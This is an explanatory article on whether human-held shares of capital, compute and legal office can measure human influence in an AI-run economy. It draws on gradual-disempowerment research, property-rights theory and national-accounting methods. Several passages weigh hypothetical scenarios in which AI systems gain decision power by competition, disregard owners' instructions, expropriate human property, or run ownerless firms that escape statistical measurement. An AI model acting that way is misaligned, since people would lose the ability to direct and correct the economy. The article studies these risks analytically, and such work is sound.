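# Human-held shares of capital, compute and legal authority as measures of influence in AI-run economies

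## What are the three shares meant to show?

A human-held share is the fraction of a resource that people legally hold, either directly or through an organisation such as a company. In an economy where AI systems do most of the work, three such shares are natural candidates for measuring human influence: the share of capital that people own, the share of computing power they control, and the share of legal offices they fill. One can at least try to count capital, chips and offices. The shares matter only as evidence of whether people still steer the economy, which is much harder to observe.

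The concern behind the three shares is gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small handovers to AI, without a sudden takeover.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues gave the argument its standard form in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025). A peer-reviewed version, *Position* (2025), followed in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning.

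The argument starts from how people influence large institutions today. Some of that influence is explicit, as when people vote or choose which products to buy. The rest is implicit and exists because institutions cannot run without people. An army needs soldiers who follow orders, a treasury needs taxpayers with incomes, and a company needs staff who come to work. These people have influence even when they aren't trying to use it. Governments and firms mostly avoid straying too far from what they want, because they would otherwise leave, strike or revolt.

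AI that can do the work weakens implicit control directly, because a firm with no human staff doesn't have to worry about workers leaving. Explicit control, such as voting and consumer choice, weakens more slowly. Citizens may still be able to vote, but a state that no longer depends on them for taxes or soldiers has less reason to keep the vote meaningful. If wages largely disappear, consumers' spending becomes a small part of total demand, even though they may still be free to choose what they buy. These losses reinforce one another, because economic power shapes politics and culture, which in turn shape what people buy and vote for.

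David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist and one of the six co-authors, gave a historical explanation for the political half of this in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. On his account, liberal democracy spread through competition between countries, because those that educated their people and let them share in government ended up with stronger armies and richer economies than those that did not. Once machines do the producing and the fighting, governments no longer face that pressure. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its operator asked.

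Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever, but they have a shrinking part in the economy and little say over where it goes. In absolute disempowerment, they become worse off and struggle to secure basic necessities. To illustrate the relative kind, suppose people start with all of an economy's income, and their income doubles while the whole economy grows a hundredfold. They are twice as rich as before but receive only 2% of the income. If influence follows income, they have lost nearly all of their influence. Duvenaud thinks absolute disempowerment would come later, once land or energy became so scarce that people had to compete with machines for it.

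So far this case rests on argument and historical analogy, and its weak points are a good reason to want a measurement. Duvenaud is open about them, and told Wiblin that he has no decisive explanation for why people could not keep collecting some small rent from the machine economy forever.

### The shares, and the thing they stand for

The human-held share of capital is the value of capital legally held by humans, directly or through organisations, divided by the value of all capital. The share of compute is the same fraction for the chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI systems, and for the processing time this equipment supplies. The share of legal offices is the fraction of posts with a legal right to decide, such as judge, minister or company director, that humans hold.

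*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, shows why someone might trust such counts. It proposes that AI agents (AI systems that pursue a task over many steps and act through tools, accounts or other software) should operate through a special kind of company with human owners, called an "A-corp". The paper considers the objection that this would speed up gradual disempowerment, and replies that people will keep the power to vote, to elect representatives and to regulate AI. It adds that a human owner will not be inclined to let the company's assets serve an AI's private goals. On this view, the holdings protect people as long as the owners and voters are human, because they have both the right and the motive to object. Wiblin put a similar argument to Duvenaud, that if humans own all the AI systems, the profits flow back to humans, who should then be more powerful than ever.

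The three shares are meant to indicate human direction, the degree to which outcomes would change if what humans want or instruct changed. Suppose most people in a country came to want fewer data centres and more housing. If the AI-run firms and agencies there would then build more housing, human direction is high, even if no person draws a plan or signs a permit. If they would build the same things as before, human direction is low, regardless of who owns the land.

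Delegation, then, is not a loss in itself. Development economists faced the same issue when they tried to measure the agency of poor people. Alkire (2008), in *Concepts and Measures of Agency*, follows the economist Amartya Sen in counting both direct control and effective power as part of agency. A person has effective power when she gets a result because she would have chosen it, even if someone else has direct control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, apply the same view to whole societies. They argue that meaningful agency doesn't require people to supervise every action, only that people can in practice shape objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, likewise distinguishes disempowerment from deference, which can be right, as it often is when children defer to their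 parents.

The counterfactual definition is incomplete, though, because it takes what humans want as given. If AI systems shape those wants, outcomes could closely follow human wishes that came from the AI systems. Political theorists call this the preference-shaping face of power.

The same gap appears in the one formal "disempowerment index" among recent papers on the subject. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a single person who takes advice from an AI "oracle", and defines that person's loss at time t as

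$$Dis_t = V^{alone}_{u_0}(x_0) - \mathbb{E}[V^{beh}_t]$$

$u_0$ stands for the person's initial preferences and $x_0$ for the starting situation. The left-hand term is the value the person could have attained without the oracle. The right-hand term is the expected value, judged by the same initial preferences, of what happens from time t onward, after the person has been responding to the advice. A positive difference means that the person would have done better alone. Fixing $u_0$ at the start keeps the standard constant, but it leaves out the case in which the relationship with the oracle changes the person's goals, which the paper reserves for future work. Even this fixed standard is hard to apply to a society, because nobody has written down humanity's initial preferences and there is no second economy without AI to compare with.

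### What would make a share a valid indicator

The three shares are meant to serve as a proxy for human direction of the economy, which is hard to observe. To be useful, they must change when human direction changes, and early enough for people to act.

Duvenaud's two historical examples help show when a share would reveal a loss of influence, though he offered them for a different purpose. The English aristocracy owned the land before the Industrial Revolution and then mostly failed to take part in the new wealth. Duvenaud's understanding is that they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms while the country became much richer, so the decline would have been visible in their share of national wealth. Kings began with absolute power and ended as figureheads, but a record of who wore the crown would have shown no change. The usefulness of the shares depends on which case is closer to an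 AI-run economy, in which AI systems do most of the work and make most of the operating decisions, whoever owns the assets. Sienicki and Sienicki describe something close to the royal case, in which formal authority persists while effective influence disappears. Kulveit and colleagues also cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues against relying on ownership.

*Who's in Charge?* describes how people could lose influence without anyone giving up a title. Before people compete with autonomous AI agents, they will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. Suppose these teams' work reflects human values less well than purely human work does, but they win the market because they are cheaper or better. Economically important work would then drift from what people want, even though humans still held every position and their shares of capital, compute and legal authority had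 not changed.

A share can also mislead in the opposite direction, by falling when human influence has not. If a country let AI agents hold their own operating accounts, the human-held share of capital would dip, even if people could close the accounts at will and nothing else had changed. Such a false alarm is less dangerous than failing to detect a real loss of influence, but after a few of them people would learn to ignore the measure.

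Detecting a loss of human control early is a harder test for these shares. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that gradual disempowerment involves subtle decreases in human control, which people might not detect before they have ceded authority. It suggests that methods like time-series forecasting or longitudinal studies might detect the trend sooner. Legal holdings seem a poor early signal, because an organisation that hands work to AI will usually let the system prepare decisions, then recommend them, then carry them out, before it changes who legally owns the assets or holds the office, if it ever does. A steady share is therefore weak evidence that all is well, though a fall might be strong evidence that something has gone wrong.

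### Concentration among humans and loss to AI

Power in an AI-run economy raises two separate questions, which people often confuse. The first is how holdings are distributed among humans, and the second is whether humans as a group still direct outcomes at all.

The human-held shares do not measure how holdings are distributed among people. The human-held share of capital would be 100% whether one person owned every company on Earth or everyone owned an equal slice. Neither arrangement determines how far people direct what the companies do. The single owner might run everything by personal command, and outcomes would then follow that one person's wishes very closely. Eight billion equal shareholders might receive dividends from firms that none of them could influence.

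A remedy for inequality may not address other kinds of disempowerment, and vice versa. *How to Count AIs* treats inequality as a matter for redistribution, perhaps aimed at people who lose their jobs to automation, and other kinds of disempowerment as a matter for politics. A generous dividend would do a lot to reduce poverty but would not, by itself, change who makes decisions. Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish power concentrated among a few humans from power that has passed to AI.

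The two questions overlap in the phrase "what humans want". Humans want different things, so a measure of human direction has to specify whose wants count and how to weigh them. Sienicki and Sienicki represent human agency as a number from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence), but they acknowledge that the scale is uncalibrated and leaves unresolved how influence is distributed among people.

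### What people have proposed so far

Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours in August 2025 that his co-author Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting platform Metaculus, was trying to build a Gradual Disempowerment Index with some other people. The aim is to turn claims such as "humans won't be able to advocate for their own interests" into something people can track. Duvenaud called this a very hard problem because it requires defining what it means for a group to want something and then reasoning about counterfactuals. He did not say what the index would count.

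Metaculus's existing indexes suggest what form the Gradual Disempowerment Index might take. *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* describes an index that pools 153 forecasting questions about American democracy, such as whether a party will keep an opponent off the ballot in a state election. The index rises when forecasters raise their probabilities. A similar disempowerment index would record expectations about the future, which could help with the timing problem, but someone would still have to write questions whose answers bear on human direction. As of July 2026, Metaculus listed three indexes, on the diffusion of AI, readiness for artificial general intelligence in 2030 and threats to US democracy, but not the Gradual Disempowerment Index.

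*Tracking AI Influence*, a public dashboard with a related purpose, aims to collect metrics of AI's influence over important functions of society. It has room for three key indicators, but its description doesn't name them. Its stated aim is to track the growth of AI's role, which is different from a decline in human direction. For example, a hospital could let AI read every scan and still change its practices as soon as its patients or doctors asked for something else.

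The AI Power Disparity Index is the most carefully worked out of the three, and it addresses distribution. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues presented the concept in *The AI Power Disparity Index* at a 2025 conference on AI, ethics and society. They want to track the power of groups of actors, such as technology companies and civil society, and they expressly set aside the power of algorithms themselves. The index would combine the bases of each group's power (what it can draw on), how it uses them, what it can affect and to what degree. Kim and colleagues have taken the first of the ten steps for building an index in a standard handbook from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which is to develop a theoretical framework. To choose the indicators, they recommend a Delphi process, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's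 answers between rounds.

One review of earlier attempts to measure power lists, among the common mistakes, reducing power to a single number and reducing it to resources such as money. Capital and compute are resources, so using human-held shares of them to measure influence risks the second mistake. Legal office is closer to power itself, but a count of office-holders shows only who has the right to decide, not whether they use it. Kulveit and colleagues propose metrics that cover decisions as well as holdings.

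Nobody appears to have proposed an index of the three shares. *I started with a workplace question*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, still lists indicators of how much influence humans retain as something for researchers to develop. The closest thing is a term in a formula by Sienicki and Sienicki, which groups "resources, decision rights, and authority" as one of four influences on whether people and AI systems can coexist stably. They don't define a scale for the term or an exact form for the formula. They suggest that separate measures may be more informative than one score, because economic benefit, oversight and the ability to contest decisions can move in different directions.

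## Why might owning capital keep humans in charge?

Of the three shares, capital has the best-developed theory behind it. Since the 1980s, some economists have argued that ownership is a form of control, even when the owner leaves daily decisions to someone else. If they are right, and the theory also applies to firms run by AI, a high human-held share of capital would be evidence that people still control the economy.

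### What an owner can do that a manager cannot

No contract covers everything. Two firms can agree on a price and a quantity, but specifying what each must do in every possible situation would cost too much, so someone has to decide the cases the contract leaves open. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, define the owner of an asset as the party with that power, which they call residual control rights. An owner can therefore sell a factory, close it or put someone else in charge of it, unless a contract or law rules this out.

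Their simplest example is a publisher who hires a printer to produce a fixed number of copies of a book, then learns that a second print run would be profitable. The contract doesn't cover a second run, so whoever owns the press decides whether to print one. If a second run makes sense, the two will probably agree on one, but a printer who owns the press can get a better price because he could refuse, even if he never does.

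Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, define ownership solely as the right to exclude others from the asset. The owner of a machine can dismiss one of the people who work on it and keep the rest, while a customer who only has a contract with the firm must either deal with the whole firm or leave. Workers who will need the machine next year therefore have a reason to please its owner now.

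Hart and Moore illustrate this with a luxury yacht. A chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine that a tycoon would value at 240. The chef can't sell the skill to anyone else or use it off the yacht. The parties can't write a contract in advance, so they bargain over the 240 after the chef has paid for the training. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs both the skipper and the tycoon. An even three-way split gives him 240/3 = 80, less than the training cost, so he doesn't train. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the skipper is a replaceable employee. The chef then splits the 240 with the tycoon alone and gets 120, so he trains. The tycoon gets the dinners he wants without giving an order or dismissing anyone, because the chef anticipates the bargaining when he decides whether to train.

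The best reason to take the capital share seriously is the theory that the people who run an asset will partly serve its owner as long as the owner could shut them out. This answers the complaint that shareholders pay no attention to their companies, since they would have some influence anyway.

Hart and Moore distinguish the right to control an asset from the right to its profits, though the two usually go together. People who held only claims to profit would have an income from the AI-run economy but no power over it, so a capital share meant to measure influence has to count control rights. Holmström (1999), in *The Firm as a Subeconomy*, objects that Hart and Moore's model, taken literally, can explain why individuals own assets but not why firms do, and firms own most large assets. Grossman and Hart note that shareholders have control as a group and delegate it to a board, so an ordinary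 shareholder is at least one step away from the power to exclude anyone from the firm's assets.

### From ownership to human direction

To get from this theory to the claim that human owners would keep directing an AI-run economy, one needs four premises:

1. Courts go on enforcing property claims, even against AI systems more capable than the owners.
2. AI systems cannot own assets.
3. Owners can replace whoever runs their assets, whether people or AI systems.
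4. AI agents follow the owner's instructions.

Suppose a woman owns a chain of warehouses that an AI system manages, and she wants to turn half of them into housing. If AI agents follow instructions, she only has to ask. If this one resists, she can replace it, and the courts will back her if it refuses to hand over control. Because no AI can own a warehouse, every warehouse has some human in her position. A human-held share of 100% would then mean that every asset in the economy had a human owner who could change its use.

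The human-held share of capital, though, is direct evidence about only one premise, that AI systems own nothing. It would not change if owners lost the practical ability to replace their managers, or if AI agents stopped following instructions. If enforcement collapsed, the share might not change at first either, because registers would still list owners whose claims no court would uphold.

The theory also gives a reason to doubt that the ban on AI ownership would last. Hart and Moore, building on Grossman and Hart, conclude that an asset is most productive when it belongs to the party whose investments matter most. Once AI systems make nearly all the important investments, this implies that they should own the assets. The exception is for people who are indispensable in some other way, such as the tycoon, who is the only customer for the dinners. Human owners would qualify only while production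 depended on human customers.

### Who relies on these premises

One reader of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied that humans would probably own the surplus throughout the transition, even if AI-run entities got the legal status of companies, and that owners could change who uses their AI labour if they disliked the results. The reader pointed to ordinary shareholders, who mostly do well out of companies they know little about. The reader also thought it likely that developers who wanted to stop their AI systems from telling serious lies would be able to, and that no powerful society would give AI systems strong property rights before it was fairly confident that they shared human values. One of the paper's co-authors accepted that AI systems may not get strong legal rights, but expected competition to give them decision-making power in practice.

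*Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel, bases its forecast on human ownership. They argue that capital today needs labour, so a third hammer adds little when a worker has only two hands. As owners accumulate hammers, each hammer earns less and wages rise, which limits how far the owners can pull ahead. Robots that can do all the work would remove this limit, because they stay useful however many there are. The share of income that goes to owners, historically between 20% and 40% in rich countries, would then rise towards 100%. Without strong redistribution, nearly everything would eventually belong to those who were richest at the time of the change, or to whichever of their heirs save the most.

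Trammell and Patel worry about inequality among humans and mostly assume that the owners will be human. In their future, even the entrepreneurs are "pieces of capital, owned and passed down". This assumes that AI systems own nothing and work for their owners, but not that people make business decisions. In a footnote, Trammell and Patel imagine a state that owns all capital while AI entrepreneurs compete and individuals decide only about consumption and politics. They do connect ownership with power, arguing that spreading capital itself, and not just its income, is presumably the main reason to keep private property in an automated economy.

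Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises Rudolf Laine's essay on capital after artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual work a human can). In Laine's scenario, AI takes over even the founding of companies, and everyone gets roughly equally good AI investment advice. All fortunes then grow at about the same rate, so the ranking of rich and poor stays the same. Laine also argues that money is bad at buying results today because the most talented people are hard to identify and often care more about their own projects than about pay. An AI worker can be copied and will work on whatever the buyer wants, within the limits of its safety training. If so, each unit of capital will give its owner more control over outcomes than it does now.

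That conclusion depends heavily on the obedience of AI agents, and it applies only to people who own capital.

### Would property law survive?

The economic theory of ownership can't support the premise that courts will keep enforcing property rights, because it takes that premise for granted. *Assets, Attributes, and Ownership*, a critique of this literature, points out that the theory implicitly assumes perfect enforcement of residual control rights. Grossman and Hart's definition of ownership excludes whatever the government or another party has "taken by force".

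Ben Thompson challenged Trammell and Patel's premise in *AI and the Human Condition*, published in his technology newsletter Stratechery in January 2026. He finds it odd to imagine that humans would still control an AI with such fantastic abilities, and that it would still operate under the property law of 2025. He thinks it more realistic that humans would lose control. If they kept control, he would expect the resulting abundance to change what people understand by property.

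Thompson's objection is a judgement about plausibility, and he doesn't describe how the law would break down. Of his two possibilities, only the loss of control over AI threatens human direction. If voters in a rich automated economy rewrote property law, owners would lose something, but people would still be deciding. In *dos capital*, another reply to the essay, Zvi Mowshowitz finds it strange that Trammell and Patel rely on permanent respect for property while proposing heavy taxes on wealth, which he regards as the mildest way of not respecting it. Such a tax would also be a human decision if a human electorate imposed it.

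In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) accept that owners don't have to be more intelligent than what they own, and note that the people who set and enforced property rights throughout history have not always been the most intelligent. As long as the gap in intelligence is modest, humans could keep control by threatening to switch off the computers that AI systems run on. If the gap grows too large, Korinek and Stiglitz think humans may lose control, just as a two-year-old could not effectively enforce property rights over adults.

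A two-year-old can inherit a house, and a trustee will look after it while the courts stop other adults from taking it. But the child has no say in whether the trustee rents out the house or sells it. Owners who depended on AI systems to protect their property might likewise have secure title and a good income but no influence over how anyone used their assets.

Trammell and Patel look for a source of power that doesn't depend on the goodwill of machines. They argue that people can have real power either because production needs them or because they can destroy things, and that the ability to destroy could stay widespread after human work has lost its value. They hope society could arrange for people to keep enough of this ability to demand a say in how laws are written. Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, replied in a comment on the essay that biological weapons, their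 main example, endanger humans much more than they endanger a state that runs on machines. He added that if the threat did work, rulers would have a strong reason to reduce the number of people able to make it. This seems a serious problem for the proposal, since the ability that protects people's property would also make them dangerous to everyone else.

### The case for AI systems respecting human property

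Assadi gives the most developed defence of lasting property rights in *The case for AI property rights*. Assadi treats secure property as a convention that benefits everyone as long as everyone expects it to last, whether or not AI systems like or need humans. Anyone who takes part in a seizure has to wonder who will be next, and people who fear seizure stop investing. Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't take Alaska's wealth, worth roughly $1 trillion excluding federal property, when they could amend the constitution and would easily win a civil war. Assadi's main explanation is that total expropriation would destroy trust in property everywhere. AI systems that robbed humans would create the same fear among themselves, even if human labour had become worthless.

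The argument depends on there being many AI systems that can't coordinate perfectly. A single AI that outgrew everyone else would have no partners to scare off by stealing, so, as Assadi accepts, it would have no practical reason not to steal everything. Assadi personally estimates a 5–10% chance of a runaway "software intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves its own software without extra chips. Assadi expects AI systems to coordinate better than people do, but still to have trouble proving what they know and committing themselves to keep promises.

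AI systems may not see an attack on human property as a threat to their own. They might think they could safely take property from humans without putting property held by AIs at risk. Assadi's historical cases are mixed. The United States broke its treaties with the Cherokees and removed them from their land, although they had taken up farming as earlier governments had urged. Assadi argues that this hurt the United States, because other tribes stopped trusting its offers and its wars with them got worse. But that distrust and fighting came from groups that might be next, and Assadi gives no sign that settlers began to fear for their own farms. Mowshowitz thinks AI systems would eventually take human property while respecting each other's, as has often happened to groups with much wealth and little power.

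British India is a more encouraging precedent for keeping property, but not for keeping influence. Assadi points out that the British did not confiscate everything and that some Indian royal houses kept their lands until 1948. Those families kept their land for generations while others ruled the country.

Assadi's defence also requires giving up the rule that AI systems own nothing. Assadi argues that human ownership will be more secure if AI systems own property too, because they will then value the property system. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, reach a similar recommendation from a game-theoretic model. They argue that under present law, humans and AI systems are likely to end up in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best strategy is to disempower or destroy the other, whatever the other does. They would let AI systems make contracts, hold property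 and sue, as corporations can. According to Assadi, their proposal assumes that AI systems will want to buy human labour, an assumption Assadi's own argument doesn't make.

Mowshowitz sees a problem whether or not AI systems can own property. If they can't, they will find it hard to trade, and the property system may stop working well. If they can, they will earn the best returns and end up with all the capital, even if nobody takes anything from a human. A modest fall in the human share of capital might therefore come from a reform that made the remaining human property safer, or it might be the start of the slide that Mowshowitz expects.

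### The remaining premises

The rule that only humans own assets could also be bypassed without legal reform, since some legal devices may let a company operate with no human owner. Even if the rule held for existing assets, the human share of capital could shrink as new kinds of capital grew outside human ownership.

Owners can keep every legal right that Grossman and Hart describe and still have trouble directing their managers. Shareholders in ordinary companies can already replace managers but often fail to direct them, partly because managers know far more about the business. Competition could make the power to replace managers even less useful if an owner who overruled a capable AI manager lost ground to rivals who didn't.

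Even a perfectly obedient AI agent has to know whose instructions come first. Astral Codex Ten suggests that governments could ask AI developers whether their models should obey the parent company or the government when the two conflict, and that a polite letter from the White House might be enough to settle the matter now. If models obeyed the government, owning capital would give people much less control, but they could still direct outcomes through the state. If models obeyed the company that built them, that company could overrule every other business that relied on them, including those in which it owned no shares.

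## How is the human-held share of capital counted?

No statistical office appears to publish a human-held share of capital. The closest existing work is on inequality, where economists have spent two decades estimating how each country's income and wealth are distributed. Their methods assume that all income ends up with people, so adding up everything that belongs to people and dividing by the total would give a share close to 100%, however much AI systems came to hold.

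### How economists assign income to people

Official national accounts give totals, such as a country's output or company profits, without showing who gets what. Distributional national accounts divide those totals among people. *Distributional National Accounts* (Piketty, Saez and Zucman, 2018) does this for the United States back to 1913, using tax records, surveys and the official accounts. The World Inequality Database, based at the Paris School of Economics, is extending the approach to the rest of the world. Its series now run to 2024 (Arias-Osorio, Bauluz and colleagues, 2025, *WID Income and Wealth Distributional Series*).

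*Distributional National Accounts Guidelines* (Chancel, Flores and colleagues, 2025) explains the database's rules with an imaginary economy whose numbers roughly resemble a rich country's. Its gross domestic product is 1,854. Subtracting 222 for the wear and tear of buildings and machines, which is nobody's income, and adding 15 of net income from abroad gives a national income of 1,647. Households receive 1,361 of it, the government 171, companies 114 and non-profit organisations 1.

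The household part is the easiest to assign, because wages go to the worker, and interest and dividends go to the asset's owner. The other 286 is not attributed to any person, so each part needs a rule for assigning it.

The 114 that companies receive is profit they have not paid out. Chancel and colleagues assign it to shareholders in proportion to the stock they own, directly or indirectly. They reason that money left in a company benefits its owners by making their shares more valuable. Leaving out retained profit can also distort the figures. A 1986 reform in the United States cut the top rate of personal income tax below the corporate rate, and many companies changed their legal form so that their profits were reported on their owners' tax returns. Measured inequality jumped, though little had changed except how the profits were reported.

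The government's 171 is mostly taxes on production, such as sales taxes. In the pretax figures, Chancel and colleagues account for these taxes by raising everyone's income by the same percentage. They spread the government's property income, which is often negative because of interest on public debt, in proportion to people's other income. They do the same with the income of non-profits and with the government's share of the retained profit of any companies it owns.

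Official accounts credit households with pension funds' investment income, although people can't spend it freely. The database's main pretax series then subtracts that income and pension contributions, and adds the pensions that retired people receive. If the system takes in more than it pays out, the series divides the surplus among people on paper, in the same proportions as the government's property income.

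By the end, all 1,647 belongs to adults aged 20 and over, with couples' income split equally between the partners. The American accounts in *Distributional National Accounts* likewise cover 100% of national income. This is useful for studying inequality, because the growth of each group's income then adds up to the growth of the whole economy. But it also makes the human share of income 100% by construction.

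One of these rules also removes information about control. Under the official rules, foreigners who own more than 10% of a company are credited with their share of its retained profit, while the share of smaller foreign shareholders is counted in the company's home country. One rationale is that small shareholders have no control over the money. Chancel and colleagues reject the distinction because a 9.9% stake hardly differs from a 10.1% stake and small investors still gain when the company grows. That is a good argument for measuring income, but a measure of influence should keep the distinction because small shareholders can profit without having control.

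### From income to wealth

Personal wealth is everything households own minus what they owe. It includes homes, land, businesses, bank deposits and shares, as well as claims on life insurers and pension funds. Chancel and colleagues exclude pension entitlements with no assets behind them, which they regard as promises of future transfers.

Researchers often have to infer who owns wealth from the income it produces. In the imaginary economy, households have 3,260 of financial assets, which earn 238 a year including retained profits, a return of 7.3%. If a woman's financial income is 73, researchers would estimate that she owns about 1,000 of assets. These figures are estimates of who owns capital, and nobody has checked them against a list of owners.

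The database's wealth series distributes only household wealth among individuals. Governments and non-profits have separate balance sheets. In the imaginary economy, households have a net wealth of 4,500, non-profits 210 and the government 412, for a total of 5,122. The human-held share is 88% if only household wealth counts as human-held, 92% if non-profit wealth counts too, and 100% if government wealth is also included.

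The choice matters because the narrower versions can change for reasons unrelated to AI. If a government sold its railways to private investors for less than they were worth, the household share would rise. Counting government wealth as human-held avoids this. Chancel and colleagues say it can make sense to attribute public wealth to individuals in a country like Norway, where the government owns a lot. They suggest dividing it in proportion to taxes or benefits, but leave the method to future research. They also point out that a smaller group controls the state's wealth in some Gulf countries.

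Even the 100% depends on how one values companies. In the imaginary economy, shares in companies are worth 2,752, but the companies' recorded assets minus debts come to 1,928. Chancel and colleagues call the gap "residual corporate wealth" and attribute it neither to individuals nor to the government. Their main measure of national wealth uses share prices and leaves the gap out. An alternative measure uses recorded assets minus debts, which reduces national wealth from 5,122 to 4,298. People, non-profits and the government would then hold 119% of it.

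The opposite happens when shares are worth less than the assets behind them, as has often been the case in Germany, Japan and France. One possible reason, according to Chancel and colleagues, is that shareholders have to share power with others who have a stake in the company, such as its workers. Similarly, if AI managers began to use a company's assets for purposes its owners didn't share, investors who noticed would pay less for the shares. But errors in the books and valuable things they leave out, such as a company's reputation, also change the gap between share value and asset value, so it would be hard to tell why it had moved.

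### The Federal Reserve's accounts

The US Federal Reserve's Distributional Financial Accounts cover household wealth but not national income. Every quarter, the Federal Reserve divides the total of each type of asset and debt on the household sector's balance sheet among groups of households, such as the richest 1%. It works out the proportions from its Survey of Consumer Finances, which asks families what they own and owe. This is more direct than inferring wealth from income, but it does not affect the human-held share, because the Federal Reserve starts with assets that already belong to households.

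*Unequal Ownership* (Eldar and Van Loo, 2023) uses these data to show who owns American companies. The bottom 90% of households held about 22% of corporate equities and mutual funds in 2000 and about 11% by late 2021, when the top tenth held the other 89% or so. The paper defines these groups by wealth in one place and by income in another, so it isn't entirely clear which measure the figures use. Over the same period, more households came to own at least a little stock, mostly through retirement accounts.

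Surveys also miss some wealth. OECD's *Bridging the gap* (2026) lists poor coverage of high-income households among the main problems in matching surveys to national accounts. When the survey answers add up to less than the official total, statisticians can scale them up to match. This is reasonable if the missing wealth belongs to rich people who didn't answer, but if some of it belonged to nobody, scaling would still attribute it to people.

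### Where capital without a human owner would go

The System of National Accounts, the international standard published by the United Nations, recognizes only certain kinds of owner. A draft chapter from the United Nations defines an "institutional unit" as an entity that can own assets and take on debts in its own right. It sorts these units into non-financial companies, financial companies, governments, households and non-profits that serve households, with a separate account for dealings with the rest of the world. AI systems can't legally own anything today, so the assets they manage are recorded under the company or person that owns them.

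Suppose a company ended up with no owners while an AI system kept running it. Statisticians would probably still classify it as a company. Its retained profit would become part of the corporate total, which the usual rule divides among people who own shares in other companies, so people would appear to receive its income. Its assets would drop out of the database's main measure of national wealth because nobody would hold shares in it, so they would be missing from both the numerator and the denominator of the human-held share. That share would stay at 100% whether it was calculated from income or wealth. Researchers who could match individual shareholders to their own firms, as some have done in Norway, would have a better chance of noticing that the company had no owners.

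Assets held abroad raise a similar problem. Every financial claim that one country has on another is a debt for the other, so the world's foreign assets and debts should be equal, but official figures show more debts than assets. Economists mostly blame accounting errors and wealth hidden in tax havens, which is recorded as a debt where it is invested but not as an asset of its owner. Chancel and colleagues adjust the two totals until they match, and attribute the missing income from tax havens to households. That seems right for now, since the hidden wealth presumably belongs to people. But an AI-run entity in a tax haven would leave the same kind of gap, and the same correction would count its holdings as human-held.

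### What the 2025 standard changed

The UN's Economic and Social Council adopted a resolution on the *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025) without a vote on 10 June 2025. The new version expands the list of assets but keeps the basic theoretical framework from 2008, which the World Inequality Database still follows.

The new version of the System of National Accounts counts both databases and the information in them as assets, while the 2008 version counted only the databases (Singh, 2025). Most companies collect their own data instead of buying them, so statisticians value the data at what it cost to produce them. The United Nations' draft chapter *Digitalisation* treats AI systems as a special type of software and encourages countries to report the value of these systems separately. It also suggests assuming a long useful life for many AI programs, because they can improve as people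 use them.

Separate figures for AI would show how much a country's AI systems are worth, but not whether any of them hold assets. A model worth $10 billion would add that amount to both national capital and the balance sheet of the company that owns it.

Crypto-assets are financial assets if someone owes the holder something in return, and the United Nations lists some of these with currency and deposits. Finance Middle East reports that certain others are now "non-produced nonfinancial assets" and count towards national wealth. No issuer keeps a list of creditors for a coin like bitcoin, and anyone with the secret key can spend it. An AI agent could have the key, but statisticians would still have to record the coin under some institutional unit, presumably the company that ran the agent. In *Digitalisation*, the treatment of non-fungible tokens (unique digital records on a blockchain)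 depends on the rights they give. A token that conveys full ownership of a house is like a title deed, so only the house counts as an asset.

The accounts also distinguish legal from economic ownership. A draft chapter in the UK Statistics Authority's *System of National Accounts Sector Accounts Chapters* (2025) defines the legal owner as the unit with a lawful claim to the asset's benefits. The economic owner can be a different unit. According to *Digitalisation*, a firm with a long-term contract for exclusive use of a server in another company's data centre is the server's economic owner if the firm bears the operating risk. The human-held share counts assets by legal owner, so figures from national balance sheets would need adjusting where the two owners differ.

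### Looking through companies that own companies

Companies own a good deal of one another. In Chancel and colleagues' imaginary economy, they hold shares and fund units worth 831, equal to about 30% of the value of all company shares. Working out how much of a company ultimately belongs to people therefore means tracing these holdings through every chain and loop of ownership. The part of a company that reaches an ultimate holder after this tracing is called the look-through share.

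Suppose people own 60% of company X, and company Y owns the other 40%. People own half of Y, and X owns the other half. If $x$ and $y$ stand for the human look-through shares, then

$$x = 0.6 + 0.4y, \qquad y = 0.5 + 0.5x$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives $x = 0.8 + 0.2x$, so $x = 1$ and $y = 1$. Both companies are 100% human-held because all their value ultimately goes to people, even though people directly own only 60% of one and 50% of the other.

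Now let a foundation with no owners take 20% of Y, which leaves people holding 30% directly. The second equation becomes $y = 0.3 + 0.5x$, which gives $x = 0.9$ and $y = 0.75$. X is now only 90% human-held, even though the foundation bought none of its shares. The human share of Y has fallen to 75%, so the foundation has 25% of Y after buying only 20%. This is because Y owns 40% of X, which owns half of Y, so Y indirectly owns 20% of itself. Outsiders own the other 80%, and the foundation's 20% is a quarter of that.

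For any number of companies, let $h_i$ be the fraction of company $i$ that people own directly, and $A_{ij}$ the fraction of company $i$ that company $j$ owns. The human look-through shares $s$ then satisfy

$$s = h + As, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = (I - A)^{-1}h$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. One can also write the answer as $h + Ah + A^2h + \dots$, which adds what people own directly, what they own through one company, what they own through two, and so on.

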